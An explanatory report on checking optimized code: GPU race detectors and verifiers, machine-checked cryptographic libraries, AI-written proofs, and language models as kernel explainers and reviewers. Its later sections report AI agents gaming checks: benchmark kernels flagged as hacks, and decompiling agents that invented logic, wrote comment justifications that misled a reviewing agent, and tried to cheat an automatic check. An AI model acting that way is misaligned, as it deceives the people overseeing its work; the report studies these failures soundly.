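Compute Sanitizer is a dynamic tool that monitors a kernel during execution, so its results cover only the inputs, launch settings and timing of that run. Vu and Tan ran it on the 82 bugs they had found with Racer. It detected all seven out-of-bounds reads and three of the six out-of-bounds writes, but none of the four data races. Volta found none of those races either, though it couldn't run many of the kernels.

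Research tools have the same limitation. iGUARD, a dynamic race detector, missed nine of the 15 races in Nayak and colleagues' test programs because those races didn't occur while it was running. It raised no false alarms, but it made programs up to 60 times slower and needed at least four times as much memory. That overhead rules out leaving it on in production, where a rare race would have more chances to occur.

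Some races also depend on the launch settings. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a sigmoid kernel written by GPT-4.1 in which each thread handles four numbers and extra code handles any left over. They report that several blocks can write the same leftover result, and that Compute Sanitizer failed to detect this. In the code as printed, however, this happens only if each block has one or two threads, so with an ordinary block size the tool would have had no race to detect.

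### GPUVerify: checking two threads instead of thousands

Static tools analyze code without running it, so they can cover runs that nobody has tried. GPUVerify, which began in 2011, simplifies checking for races by considering only two threads. As *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains, every race is a conflict between exactly two threads. Proving that an arbitrary pair can't conflict therefore rules out races among all the threads.

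For the summing step above, call the two threads i and j. Thread i writes to position i, and thread j reads position j + 16. A solver then looks for two different thread numbers below 32 with:

$$i = j + 16$$

It finds i = 16 and j = 0, which is the race. If each thread wrote only to its own position, the condition would be i = j, which two different threads can't satisfy.

GPUVerify turns the kernel into a sequential program that runs two threads and logs their memory accesses. To account for the other threads, it assumes very little about what shared memory contains. A proof therefore holds whatever the other threads do, but GPUVerify may also warn about errors that depend on values that could never occur.

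GPUVerify also needs loop invariants, so it generates many candidates from patterns common in real kernels. It repeatedly discards those it can't prove, until it can prove all the remaining ones together. If these are too weak, it can report an error in a correct kernel.

### Faial and FaialAA: analyzing access patterns

Faial, which *Checking Data-Race Freedom of GPU Kernels, Compositionally* introduced, doesn't need loop invariants. It reduces a kernel to a list of the positions that each thread reads and writes, and ignores the values stored there. The summing step becomes:

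```text
if tid < 32 { read[tid + 16]; write[tid] }
```

This works well when positions depend only on thread numbers and sizes. It is less certain when a kernel looks up a position in memory, as in this shortened example from a particle simulation:

```cuda
int p = particle[i];
newVel[p] = ...;
```

Two threads race here only if the list `particle` contains the same number twice. Faial doesn't track the list's contents, so it reports a race that may not exist.

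Liew and colleagues built a successor, FaialAA, that separates definite alarms from doubtful ones. An alarm is a real race if neither the positions nor the branches involved depend on unknown values. Otherwise, FaialAA reports the variable it had to approximate, so a person knows what to check. Of 2,770 kernels, 59.5% had no such unknowns. Volta can settle some doubtful cases because it tracks values.

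### False alarms and missed races

Liew and colleagues compared the three tools on 226 kernels that earlier researchers had assumed to be mostly free of races:

| Tool | Judged race-free | Unconfirmed alarms only | Confirmed race | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUVerify | 194 | 17 | Cannot confirm | 15 |
| Faial | 207 | 11 | Cannot confirm | 8 |
| FaialAA | 212 | 4 | 10 | 0 |

*Provable GPU Data-Races in Static Race Detection* (2022) reports that Faial judged all ten kernels with confirmed races to be race-free, and that GPUVerify did so for two of them. Liew and colleagues attribute such misses to unsupported C++ features or bugs in the tools. According to the paper, Faial's method catches every race and errs only by raising false alarms, but that guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in the software that implements it.

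For at least half of the ten kernels, the fault was that the conditions of use were missing or misstated. With the right conditions, FaialAA found no race.

The researchers also collected six races that developers had already fixed in OpenMM, a molecular simulation library, and Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's library for training language models. FaialAA correctly classified both the faulty and the repaired version in five cases, while GPUVerify and Faial each did so in two. GPUVerify missed the races in two Megatron-LM kernels, apparently because it ignores arrays whose element type is unspecified.

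Nayak and colleagues' 22 programs produced many more false alarms:

| Tool | Races missed (of 15) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| iGUARD | 9 | 0 |
| GPUVerify | 0, but one program with two races was unsupported | 35 |
| FaialAA | 6 | 16 |
| HGRD | 0 | 0 |

HGRD is the researchers' own static tool. It also reads the CPU code that launches the kernel, which often rules out an apparent race. In Kaldi, a speech recognition toolkit, one kernel copies the upper half of a matrix to the lower half:

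```cuda
if (j > i && j < rows)
  A[j * cols + i] = A[i * cols + j];
```

The CPU code checks that the matrix is square before launching the kernel. Without this check, a matrix with only two columns would cause a race, because the thread with i = 0 and j = 2 would write to `A[4]` while the thread with i = 1 and j = 2 read it. HGRD passes the condition to its solver, but GPUVerify and FaialAA analyze only the kernel and raise a false alarm. Missing information of this kind accounts for 24 of GPUVerify's 35 false alarms and 14 of FaialAA's 16.

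However, the test set favors HGRD because the CPU code is what prevents the race in 12 of the 15 race-free programs. The other tools would probably have lower false alarm rates on an ordinary collection of kernels.

Tools also differ over harmless races. FaialAA doesn't count it as an error when several threads write the same value to the same place. LARK rejects every race, including the harmless one it found in a production kernel, llm.c's softmax. That kernel reads a neighboring result while another thread may be writing it, then discards what it read.

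### ProofWright: language models that write the annotations

Another approach is to state in the code which thread may access which memory, and have a verifier check that the code complies. VerCors, which Browne and colleagues also used for their memory and race checks, does this with permissions. Each memory location has a total permission of 1. A thread needs all of it to write and any fraction of it to read, so no thread can write while another has access.

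An annotation at the top of the kernel divides up the permissions at launch. This one lets each thread write to its own position in `C`:

```text
requires Perm(C[blockDim.x * blockIdx.x + threadIdx.x], write);
```

If the kernel has barriers, further annotations describe how the permissions change at each one. VerCors then has to prove that the threads' positions don't overlap and that they lie inside the array. This proof rules out both data races and out-of-bounds accesses.

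Writing these annotations takes expert work. In ProofWright, a system built by Chatterjee and colleagues, a language model writes them. When VerCors rejected an attempt, the model received the error message and tried again. They tested the system on kernels that Claude Sonnet 4 had written for the 100 problems in KernelBench's first level.

| Result | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Memory safety and race freedom proved | 74 |
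| Solver too unstable to finish the proof | 17 |
| Model could not find suitable annotations | 9 |

The process took about three minutes per kernel on average. The 26 failures don't show that those kernels were faulty. In one correct example, a loop added several products in each iteration, a common way to speed up matrix multiplication. VerCors could not verify it until the researchers either removed two of the products or limited the facts that the solver had to consider. So an ordinary optimization can make correct code harder to verify.

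The model needed a lot of help with VerCors, which has few public examples to learn from. It verified no kernels without documentation, and still none when given documentation, sample programs and explained errors. With ten worked examples added, it verified 13. It verified 74 after it also wrote itself a guide to the method, which it updated after each success. The researchers reviewed every update.

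A wrong annotation usually makes the proof fail. But a successful proof applies only to kernel launches that meet its stated conditions, and the model often fixed the block size in those conditions, for example at 256 threads. The researchers also ran basic checks for conditions that no launch could meet, because these would make the proof worthless.

ProofWright also tries to prove that a kernel matches its PyTorch reference. It succeeded for 14 simple kernels, in which each thread computes one output, and for part of three others. A language model first writes a mathematical description of the kernel and proves it equal to the reference in Rocq, a proof assistant. It then turns the description into a VerCors annotation, and a person has to check this last step.

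In the published ReLU example, the Rocq description uses the correct formula, (x + |x|)/2, but the printed annotation and kernel both leave out the brackets. For an input of 2, they give 3 instead of 2. This may only be a misprint, but VerCors should still accept the kernel, since it does exactly what its annotation requires.

VerCors also didn't support tensor core instructions at the time of the study, so ProofWright couldn't verify the fastest kind of matrix multiplication kernel.

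### Languages that rule out these faults

Rust builds similar rules into its compiler. One part of a program may change a piece of data, or several parts may read it, but not both at once, and the compiler rejects code that breaks this rule. Rust also prevents out-of-bounds accesses. Programmers can bypass these protections only in sections they mark as unsafe. Chatterjee and colleagues note that AI systems proving properties of safe Rust code therefore don't have to prove memory safety or race freedom separately.

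Rust's rule is awkward for GPU kernels, where thousands of threads write to different parts of the same array at once. Descend, a research language modeled on Rust, handles this with views, which split an array into non-overlapping parts in fixed ways. Each thread receives its own part, and the compiler tracks which threads may use which memory. The summing step from `reduceMultiPass` would not compile as ordinary safe code, because one thread reads a position that another is writing.

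The particle simulation is harder to write this way, because its positions come from a list that isn't available to the compiler. Descend lets programmers mark such code as unsafe, but then they have to rule out data races themselves. Reviewers can at least concentrate on the marked sections.

Triton's compiler places the barriers, but programmers still write the masks that limit memory accesses, so a kernel can read or write out of bounds. The flash-linear-attention kernel that wrote past the end of its output was a Triton kernel missing such a limit.

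## Cryptographic code shipped with machine-checked proofs

Proofs about GPU kernels still come mostly from research projects, but browsers, operating systems and cloud services already run fast cryptographic code that comes with proofs. Few people could check that code by reading it.

OpenSSL's assembly for AES-GCM, which encrypts most secure web traffic, processes six blocks of data at once. To keep the processor busy, it also runs the encryption 12 blocks ahead of the step that detects tampering. A retrospective by Project Everest (2025), a research effort that began at Microsoft, describes how its members proved this code correct. One of them spent two days convinced that the code was wrong in a rare case, then proved that it handled that case correctly.

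Proofs about cryptographic code cover up to three properties:

- **Functional correctness:** For every permitted input, the code computes the mathematical function in its specification.
- **Memory safety:** The code reads and writes only the memory that it is supposed to use.
- **Constant time:** The instructions that the code runs and the addresses that it accesses don't depend on secret data.

Constant-time code matters because running time can reveal secrets. If a program does an extra multiplication whenever a bit of the key is 1, an attacker who times it can learn about the key. Comparing outputs can't detect this leak because the outputs are correct.

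### Addition with delayed carries

Curve25519, a widely used method for agreeing on encryption keys, does its arithmetic modulo p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19, which means that only the remainder after division by p matters. The specification of addition is one line:

$$\text{add}(x, y) = (x + y) \bmod p$$

A 255-bit number doesn't fit into a 64-bit register. In the representation that Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2020), in *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, use for 64-bit processors, five variables called limbs hold 51 bits each. Fast code then adds two numbers like this:

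```c
r0 = x0 + y0;
r1 = x1 + y1;
r2 = x2 + y2;
r3 = x3 + y3;
r4 = x4 + y4;
```

This code never carries from one limb to the next or computes a remainder. Each limb has 13 spare bits, enough for 13 additions in a row even if each one doubles the limbs, so the program can carry once at the end.

The same method works in decimal. To compute 58 + 67 modulo 97, a program adds the digits separately and gets 11 tens and 15 ones. Carrying turns this into 1 hundred, 2 tens and 5 ones. Since 100 is 3 more than 97, the program can replace the hundred with 3, which gives 28, the remainder of 125 divided by 97. For Curve25519, a carry out of the top limb represents 2²⁵⁵, so the program replaces it with 19 and avoids a slow division.

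A proof of the five additions has to establish this, where ≡ means that both sides leave the same remainder:

$$r_0 + 2^{51}r_1 + 2^{102}r_2 + 2^{153}r_3 + 2^{204}r_4 \equiv x + y \pmod p$$

The equation is easy to check by hand if no limb overflows. But whether a limb can overflow depends on everything the program did to the limbs earlier, and people get this wrong. In a talk on their work, Erbsen and colleagues quote a message about OpenSSL's code for P-256, another widely used curve. Several comments in that code incorrectly said "doesn't overflow", and the first fix was also incorrect.

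### Fiat Cryptography: generating code from templates

Erbsen and colleagues built Fiat Cryptography, which generates such arithmetic along with its proof:

1. Experts write each algorithm once in the proof assistant Rocq (then called Coq), for any modulus and any number of limbs, and prove it correct.
2. A developer supplies the modulus and the processor's word size.
3. A compiler fills in these values and removes all lists and loops, which leaves straight-line code like the five additions above.
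4. The compiler works out the range of every variable and chooses its size. If two inputs can each be as large as 2³¹, their sum can reach 2³², one more than 32 bits can hold, so it gets a 64-bit variable.
5. The tool prints the result as C, Go or Rust.

The researchers also proved the compiler's steps correct, but the user still has to trust the C compiler and the program that prints the C code. When they first tried to run their P-256 code, the GCC compiler translated it incorrectly and Clang crashed.

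These are their measurements on an Intel processor, in clock cycles:

| Code | Curve25519 multiplication | P-256 point addition |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest assembly tested | 121,444 | About 550 |
| Fiat Cryptography's C | 152,195 | 1,143 |
| Fastest unverified C tested | 168,502 | 1,151 |

The generated code is at least as fast as C that experts wrote by hand. Assembly is faster, especially for P-256, where C compilers handle carries poorly.

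Google's cryptographic library BoringSSL adopted the code, and Chrome has used it for Curve25519 since version 64. BoringSSL's developers later wanted to speed up some operations with lookup tables, but they did not think it worthwhile to modify the existing assembly and review the changes. Instead, they generated new C code without consulting the researchers. Together with their handwritten table code, it ran more than twice as fast as the old version and replaced the assembly. For P-256, they kept an assembly option for servers that need the speed. *Fiat Cryptography*, a later presentation, estimates that probably over 95% of browsers' HTTPS connections run generated code from the project.

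### HACL* and EverCrypt: a language for verified code

For Project Everest's library HACL*, by contrast, programmers write the implementation themselves in F*, a language designed for proofs, along with a mathematical specification. To prove that the two match, F* splits the claim into many small conditions and passes most of them to an SMT solver. A tool called KaRaMeL then translates the program into C.

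HACL* gives secret integers their own type. F* rejects a program that divides by a secret integer, branches on it or uses it as an array index, because the secret's value could then affect the running time.

The original *HACL* paper reports that the C code was as fast as the best pure C in OpenSSL but 1.1 to 5.7 times slower than the fastest vectorized assembly. The project therefore added Vale, a tool for proving assembly code correct. EverCrypt puts the C and assembly versions behind one interface and picks the fastest version for the user's processor.

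The team's first verified assembly for AES-GCM was 6.5 times slower than OpenSSL's, so they went on to prove OpenSSL's version correct. That took so much work that some of them then tried starting from a clean version that kept the encryption instructions together and put the tamper detection after them. They used transformations, also proved correct, to turn it into the fast version, much as SLOTHY reorders readable assembly. The clean version needed a third as many lines of proof as the fast one.

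On some older processors, the clean version was also faster, which surprised the team. An automatic search over the transformations then found a separate version for each processor, more than any team could maintain by hand. These versions beat OpenSSL by up to 27%.

Firefox, Linux and Python now include code from the project. Even with the proofs, their developers wanted readable C that they could review in the usual way and maintain if the researchers left. KaRaMeL therefore generates C with comments, conventional formatting and extra parentheses that only human readers need.

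### s2n-bignum: proving hand-tuned assembly

Amazon Web Services (AWS) starts from the fast code. Its library s2n-bignum contains assembly that programmers tuned by hand and with SLOTHY, and each routine has a proof in HOL Light, a proof assistant. The library's soundness document explains what a proof involves:

1. A program extracts the bytes of the finished routine from the compiled file.
2. A formal model of an Arm or x86 processor decodes them and defines how each instruction changes the registers and memory.
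3. The proof's author states what must be true at the start (for example, that the numbers m and n are in the right places) and at the end (that the output is m·n mod p, and that nothing else has changed except the items on a list).
4. HOL Light executes the instructions on variables, and the author proves that the result matches the statement.

Because the proof is about the machine code, nobody has to trust a compiler. *Fast, constant-time, correct* (Bernstein, 2025) describes a GCC bug that went unnoticed for two years. The compiler treated `memcmp`, which compares all the bytes it is given, like `strncmp`, which stops at a zero byte. Compilers can also add branches to constant-time code.

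Since late 2025, s2n-bignum has also had proofs of memory safety and constant-time execution. They now cover every routine used by AWS-LC, Amazon's cryptographic library, except one that handles only public data and has a name ending in `VARIABLE_TIME` as a warning.

The proofs still rely on the processor model being accurate. On every automated test run, AWS spends 30 minutes executing random instructions on both the model and a real chip and comparing the results. The model covers a single core and leaves out speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether it needs them, which can also leak secrets.

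Amazon Web Services' *Formally verified AES-XTS* describes another encryption routine as too complex for manual review to guarantee its correctness. The replacement, which was proved correct, ran about as fast as the original or slightly faster on inputs of typical size.

### CryptOpt and Jasmin

*CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) makes Fiat Cryptography's code faster and removes the need to trust a C compiler. It starts with a correct assembly version of a Fiat program. It then randomly replaces an instruction with an equivalent one or moves an operation, times both versions on the actual processor, keeps the faster one, and repeats. Unlike STOKE, CryptOpt tries only changes that should preserve the result.

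A separate checker runs the Fiat program and the final assembly with variables in place of input values, rewrites the resulting formulas into a standard form, and accepts the assembly only if the two results match. The checker has a correctness proof in Rocq. Most equivalence checkers, including Alive2, have no such proof.

Kuepper and colleagues tested nine moduli on eight types of x86 processor. On average, CryptOpt's code was 1.42 times as fast as GCC's and 1.19 times as fast as Clang's. It was also 1.05 times as fast as hand-optimized assembly from Bitcoin's cryptographic library, but CryptOpt's code for that comparison has no proof because the checker could not yet handle it.

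The routines have hundreds of instructions, many more than most superoptimizers can handle. They are also constant-time, so they can't branch on secret data or use it to choose an address. This leaves an ordinary compiler little to optimize, but it makes it much easier to check that two versions of a routine are equivalent.

Jasmin is a language that gives programmers nearly the control of assembly while letting them write loops and functions. Its compiler has a correctness proof, so a programmer can prove properties of the source and carry them over to the assembly. *The Last Mile* (2019) applies this approach to high-speed cryptography. *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* (2025) extends it to the security property that an attacker who can get other ciphertexts decrypted still can't distinguish the secret key in a message from random bits.

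### Post-quantum code and proofs written by AI

Large quantum computers could break Curve25519 and P-256, so libraries are adding two newer standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. AWS-LC takes its implementations of both from open-source projects that supply proofs. According to *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, a talk by two AWS engineers, AWS-LC's ML-KEM code is 2.08 to 2.78 times as fast as earlier implementations on Amazon's Arm processors and 1.5 to 2 times as fast on x86.

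The proofs don't cover the whole program equally. mlkem-native, the project behind the ML-KEM code, has proofs that its Arm and x86 assembly computes the right results. For its C code, it proves memory safety and the absence of errors such as integer overflow, but not that the results are right. The two kinds of proof meet where C calls assembly. For the number-theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that speeds up multiplication, the HOL Light proof establishes two facts for inputs between −8,191 and 8,191:

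- Every output lies between −23,594 and 23,594.
- The outputs equal the transform of the inputs, modulo 3,329.

The C proof assumes only the range. People copy such assumptions by hand from one proof system to the other, with comments as reminders to keep the two in sync.

In their talk, Kostic and Chapman (2026) describe how AI changed this work. Their team wrote all the ML-KEM assembly proofs by hand. For ML-DSA, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the ML-KEM transform, its proof and the ML-DSA transform, and asked it to prove the latter. Claude wrote a draft, and an engineer corrected it with Claude's help. Proving the forward and inverse transforms took two weeks. For the next routine, Claude could run HOL Light itself, and the proof took a week, with an engineer still guiding Claude. The ML-KEM version of that proof is 2,800 lines long and covers 150 lines of code.

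*s2n-bignum-bench* (Rao, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from two months earlier, reported much less favorable results. It turned the library's proofs into 2,284 tasks, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved at most 5.3% of them. But the model had only one attempt at each task, could not run HOL Light and was given no related proofs. The difference between the two results therefore reflects working conditions more than which model is better. Both models are now well behind the best.

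Nobody has to read an AI-written proof, however long, because a proof checker can verify it. One such checker, HOL Light, builds every proof from ten basic rules in a core of about 400 lines, and a mistake anywhere else makes the proof fail. Bernstein (2026) observes that people with enough confidence in proof checkers have been "happily letting LLMs write proofs".

### Bugs in verified libraries

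Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who helped develop HACL* and co-founded the company Cryspen, reviewed the library's record over nine years in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). Bhargavan reports that developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the roughly 1,800 lines of unproved C that connect the library to different platforms.

He was writing during a dispute over libcrux, Cryspen's newer library. Cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, had reported several vulnerabilities in Cryspen's code. Bhargavan acknowledged two bugs in unverified parts of libcrux and wrote that nobody had found any in the verified code. Symbolic Software replied with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) ("CE Labs" is its name for Cryspen), which describes three mistakes in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM.

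One concerns a step that expands a number y of d bits. The standard rounds 3,329·y / 2ᵈ to the nearest whole number. Programs do this by adding half the divisor before dividing and rounding down:

| Version | Formula before rounding down | Result for d = 1, y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | (3,329·y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ | 0 |
| libcrux's specification | (3,329·y + 1,664) / 2ᵈ | 832 |

The number 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down, and belongs in the opposite step, which divides by 3,329. The running code used the correct formula, so a proof that it matched the specification should have failed. According to Symbolic Software, the build system accepted the relevant proofs without checking them, although the project's documentation listed that part as verified. The other two mistakes were a missing transform in the encryption specification and a claim that certain 12-bit numbers fit into one bit.

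None of the three mistakes made the code that users run incorrect, so Bhargavan's statement holds for that code. But users had less assurance than the documentation led them to expect. A person found the mistakes by reading, which was feasible because a specification is much shorter and plainer than optimized code.

Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, counts thirteen vulnerabilities in two Cryspen libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the nine, a byte-order mistake, caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) puts the total at sixteen across six projects. Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to flyingpenguin's blog post *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*.

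Kobeissi found that AWS had the same types of gap but managed them better, with clear documentation and proofs that run automatically. AWS warns that its elliptic-curve proof assumes Fiat Cryptography's specification of the arithmetic, while some configurations use s2n-bignum's routines, which are proved against a different specification. The combined result therefore depends on the two specifications agreeing. mlkem-native's maintainers also warn that users who assemble the code themselves may get different bytes from the ones in the proof, because some assemblers swap operands to save space.

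### What GPU kernels lack

Several features that make cryptographic code suitable for proofs are missing from most GPU kernels:

| Feature | Cryptographic routines | GPU kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Exact whole numbers | Rounded numbers |
| Specification | A published standard | Usually a PyTorch program |
| Lifetime | Many years | Often one GPU generation |
| Threads | One | Thousands |
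| Lowest level with public documentation | Machine code | PTX |

Rounded arithmetic makes proofs harder but not impossible. John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light and leads much of the work on s2n-bignum, verified floating-point code at Intel before working on cryptography.

A small number of routines also handle most cryptographic operations. Curve25519 and P-256 account for over 99% of the connections in which Chrome agrees on a key using elliptic curves. Two weeks is a short time to spend on a proof for code that will run for years. It is harder to justify for a kernel that someone will replace when the next GPU or number format arrives, although AI-written proofs such as LARK's could change that.

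The documentation gap limits what even a finished proof can guarantee. s2n-bignum's proofs apply to the bytes that the processor runs, while a proof about PTX holds for the machine code only if `ptxas`, NVIDIA's translator from PTX to machine code, translates correctly.

Many GPU kernels do share the fixed control flow that makes cryptographic code easy to check, and Volta relies on it.

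## Machine-written explanations of optimized code

Most GPU kernels have no proof, so an engineer who can't follow one may ask an AI system to explain it. The answer can contain three kinds of statement. These examples are about Boehm's second matrix kernel, in which two changed lines of index arithmetic made the code more than six times as fast:

| Kind of statement | Example | How to check it |
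|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Each thread computes one entry of the product | Read the code |
| Reason for the speed | Neighboring threads read neighboring addresses, so the hardware merges their reads | Change the code and time it |
| Checkable claim | At this matrix size, the kernel computes the same function as the first version | Run an equivalence checker |

When a tool has checked a claim, an engineer can rely on the claim without trusting whoever wrote it. LARK's grouped instructions and ProofWright's annotations are claims of this kind. Someone still has to read the claim, because a true claim can be too weak to be useful.

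An explanation of code can be accurate and still omit a detail that affects the result. The blog Hooked on Mnemonics Worked for Me describes language models that found the right functions in a decompiled program and interpreted its main loop correctly, but made mistakes with details such as integer sizes. The explanation "it adds 1" is correct for both 32-bit and 64-bit integers, but adding 1 to 4,294,967,295 gives 0 in 32 bits and 4,294,967,296 in 64 bits.

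### Language models as kernel reviewers

Sakana's revised system, described in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, uses language models to screen kernels before testing them, because compiling a kernel takes at least a minute. In each round the system writes eight kernels. Three verifiers look for compilation, memory and numerical errors and vote on each kernel, and the four with the most votes go on to GPU testing.

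The verifiers were right 82% of the time on compilation, 80% on memory access and 73% on numerical errors. The researchers tuned each verifier on only 30 kernels, half of them faulty, so one kernel changes the result by about three percentage points. The tuned instructions also worked on about 20 new kernels. This accuracy is good enough for screening, where a wrong vote wastes one test or loses one candidate.

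The same accuracy would be poor for a final review in which few kernels are faulty. If a verifier were right 73% of the time on both good and faulty kernels, and reviewed 453 kernels of which four were faulty, it would catch about three of the faulty ones and wrongly flag about 121 good ones.

The figures 453 and four come from *KernelBench-Verified*, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to review every kernel that had passed the hidden tests and beaten the TF32 baseline. Each judge received the reference and the kernel's source code, measured speed and memory use.

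| Flagged as a hack by | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Both judges | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 only | 34 |
| Claude only | 8 |
| Neither | 405 |

The judges agreed on 91% of the kernels, mostly because each judge passed nearly all of them. Of the 48 kernels that at least one judge flagged, they agreed on only six. The researchers examined those six by hand and found four hacks and two false alarms, although another part of the appendix describes all six as confirmed.

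Both false alarms involved kernels with loops fixed to the benchmark's dimensions, including the 64-channel kernel described earlier. The judges had explained the code correctly, but their instructions told them to consider other shapes, which the researchers don't require kernels to support.

More than four of the kernels are probably faulty. Most of GPT-5.5's other flags concerned special cases such as NaN, which would count as failures in the twelve-gate audit. The researchers say Claude's other eight flags were for incorrect algebra whose errors stayed within the tolerance, so those kernels seem to be wrong too. They don't report checking any of the 405 kernels that both judges passed.

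A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Both judges flagged the cumulative product kernel described earlier. After filling its output with zeros, it runs this loop (shortened here):

```cuda
for (int j = 0; j < cols; ++j) {
  prod *= x[j];
  out[j] = prod;
  if (prod == 0.0f) break;
}
```

Claude incorrectly wrote that inputs of 1 or more would leave zeros at the end of the row. The loop stops early only when the product is zero, so for a row of ones it runs to the end and correctly returns all ones. GPT-5.5 gave the right reason, which is that an infinity or NaN may follow the zero.

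The judges disagreed in a similar way about a kernel by Gemini 3 Flash. The reference scales 32 vectors to length 1, then divides them all by their combined length. The kernel always divides by √32, which is correct if every vector has length 1. GPT-5.5 noted that a vector of zeros can't be scaled to length 1. With one such vector, the combined length is √31, so the kernel's results are 1.6% too small. Claude also objected that the kernel normalizes along the wrong dimension, but a kernel with that mistake would almost certainly have failed the ordinary tests.

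A judge would be more useful if it had to supply an input on which the kernel fails, since a program can run the kernel on that input and compare the outputs. *KernelBench-Verified* suggests having language models read each kernel and generate inputs that target its likely weaknesses. A wrong explanation would then waste only one test.

### PerfCoder's stated strategies

In *PerfCoder*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models to state their optimization strategies before writing the faster code. On 978 C++ programs from programming contests, the best version that wrote its own code had 7 billion parameters and achieved an average speedup of 2.50, counting each incorrect program as a speedup of 1.

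Another language model wrote the strategies in the training data by comparing slow programs with fast ones and describing the differences. These descriptions are therefore plausible explanations written afterwards, and nobody measured how much each change contributed to the speedup.

Two of the experiments help show whether the strategies matter. In one, the researchers trained the same model without them:

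| Training | Average speedup | Correct and at least 10% faster | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| With strategies | 2.50 | 33.1% | 43.5% |
| Without strategies | 2.11 | 32.6% | 63.1% |

Learning the strategies led to larger speedups but also to many more broken programs.

In the other experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the code. The code's average speedup was 1.50 when the model had no strategies, 1.32 when it used its own and 2.52 when it used PerfCoder's, so the text of the strategies clearly affects the code. The researchers then trained a smaller version of PerfCoder further, rewarding it for the speed of the resulting programs. Its strategies raised GPT-5's average speedup from 1.96 to 4.82. But this reward depends only on whether a strategy leads to fast code, so a strategy with a mistaken reason can score as well as one with a correct reason.

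For an individual program, the stated strategies may explain little of the gain. In the paper's case study, PerfCoder's strategies were faster input and output functions, fixed-size arrays and tighter loop limits. PerfCoder's own code was 3.75 times as fast as the original, while the larger model, given the same strategies, wrote code that was 11.78 times as fast. Something outside those strategies must account for the difference. Timing all eight combinations of the three changes would show what each one contributes, but Yang and colleagues don't report such a test.

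Some strategies are also so common that a model could recommend them without analyzing the program and usually be right. Faster input and output, for example, appeared in 86.7% of the training pairs before the researchers rebalanced them.

### Decompiled video games

Decompilation turns a program's machine code back into source code. Hobbyists use it to recover the source of old video games, and many aim for a "matching" version, which must compile to exactly the same bytes as the original. FanGamesDB's *How a game gets decompiled* (2026) describes the process:

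1. Find the compiler and settings that the original developers used.
2. Split the game into assembly files that build back into an identical copy.
3. Replace the assembly with C, one function at a time.
4. Compile each function, compare the bytes and revise the C until they match.

Testing for a match is a way to check the readable version. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that this pass-or-fail test suits AI agents because they can keep trying to pass it for hours without a person grading the results. It adds that AI is mostly finishing projects that volunteers had already worked on for five or six years.

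In October 2026 the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of decompilation (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). Its administrator, known as Encounter, acknowledged that AI can speed up the work significantly, given the right guidance, human input and code reviews.

Without the comparison, readable code can be badly wrong. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes using AI agents to decompile a first-person shooter. In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They covered about 80% of the game, and it started and loaded maps. The code was "extremely readable", but it used wrong types and memory layouts, and the agents had invented some logic and removed some. They had also replaced simple memory reads with lookups that were orders of magnitude slower.

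The reviewing agent missed many of these changes because it accepted the justifications the other agents had written in comments instead of checking the code against the original game. Heumann compares this to prompt injection, in which a model treats text it is reading as instructions.

The developers then added an automatic check. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* and reports that the agents tried to cheat the check at first. The rebuilt source now contains 99% of the game's functions, and 83% match byte for byte.

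Even a perfect byte match doesn't verify variable names or comments, because compilers normally discard them. If a variable named `ammo` holds the player's health, the bytes still match. Chris Lewis, a hobbyist quoted by Willison (2025), therefore also asks that the C be simple and look like something a developer of the time would plausibly have written, which a person has to judge.

Byte-for-byte matching is also too strict for explaining an optimized kernel. Source code that compiles to the same instructions would usually have to include the same tiling and memory placement, so it would be nearly as hard to follow as the kernel itself. A developer who wants a three-line version of a matrix kernel needs a tool, such as Volta or Racer, that accepts different instructions.

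### Whether explanations help people find faults

Nobody seems to have tested whether AI explanations help people find faults in GPU kernels. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It studied 48 people, half novices and half experts, working out what programs do without their source code. Each person examined two programs and had a language model's help with one, chosen at random.

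The researchers graded written solutions from 0 to 8 and divided each score by the time taken. With the model's help, novices' scores per minute roughly doubled, to about the experts' level. Experts' scores per minute did not change significantly.

The models did best on functions that implement well-known algorithms, giving 85% of them a suitable name, compared with 66% for people. They were no better than people on other functions. This may limit their value for optimized kernels, where the algorithm is often familiar and the difficult part is the unusual code that implements it.

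People who added more names and comments by hand tended to understand the programs better, but there was no such link for names and comments written by the models. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name makes people commit to an idea of what the code does. Alternatively, people who understand a program may find more to name.

People got worse results when they asked a model to find security flaws. Three people reported a buffer overflow that the model had invented, and each spent more than three times as long as average on the function where it supposedly occurred. People who used this feature more also tended to score lower, though they may have turned to it because they were stuck.

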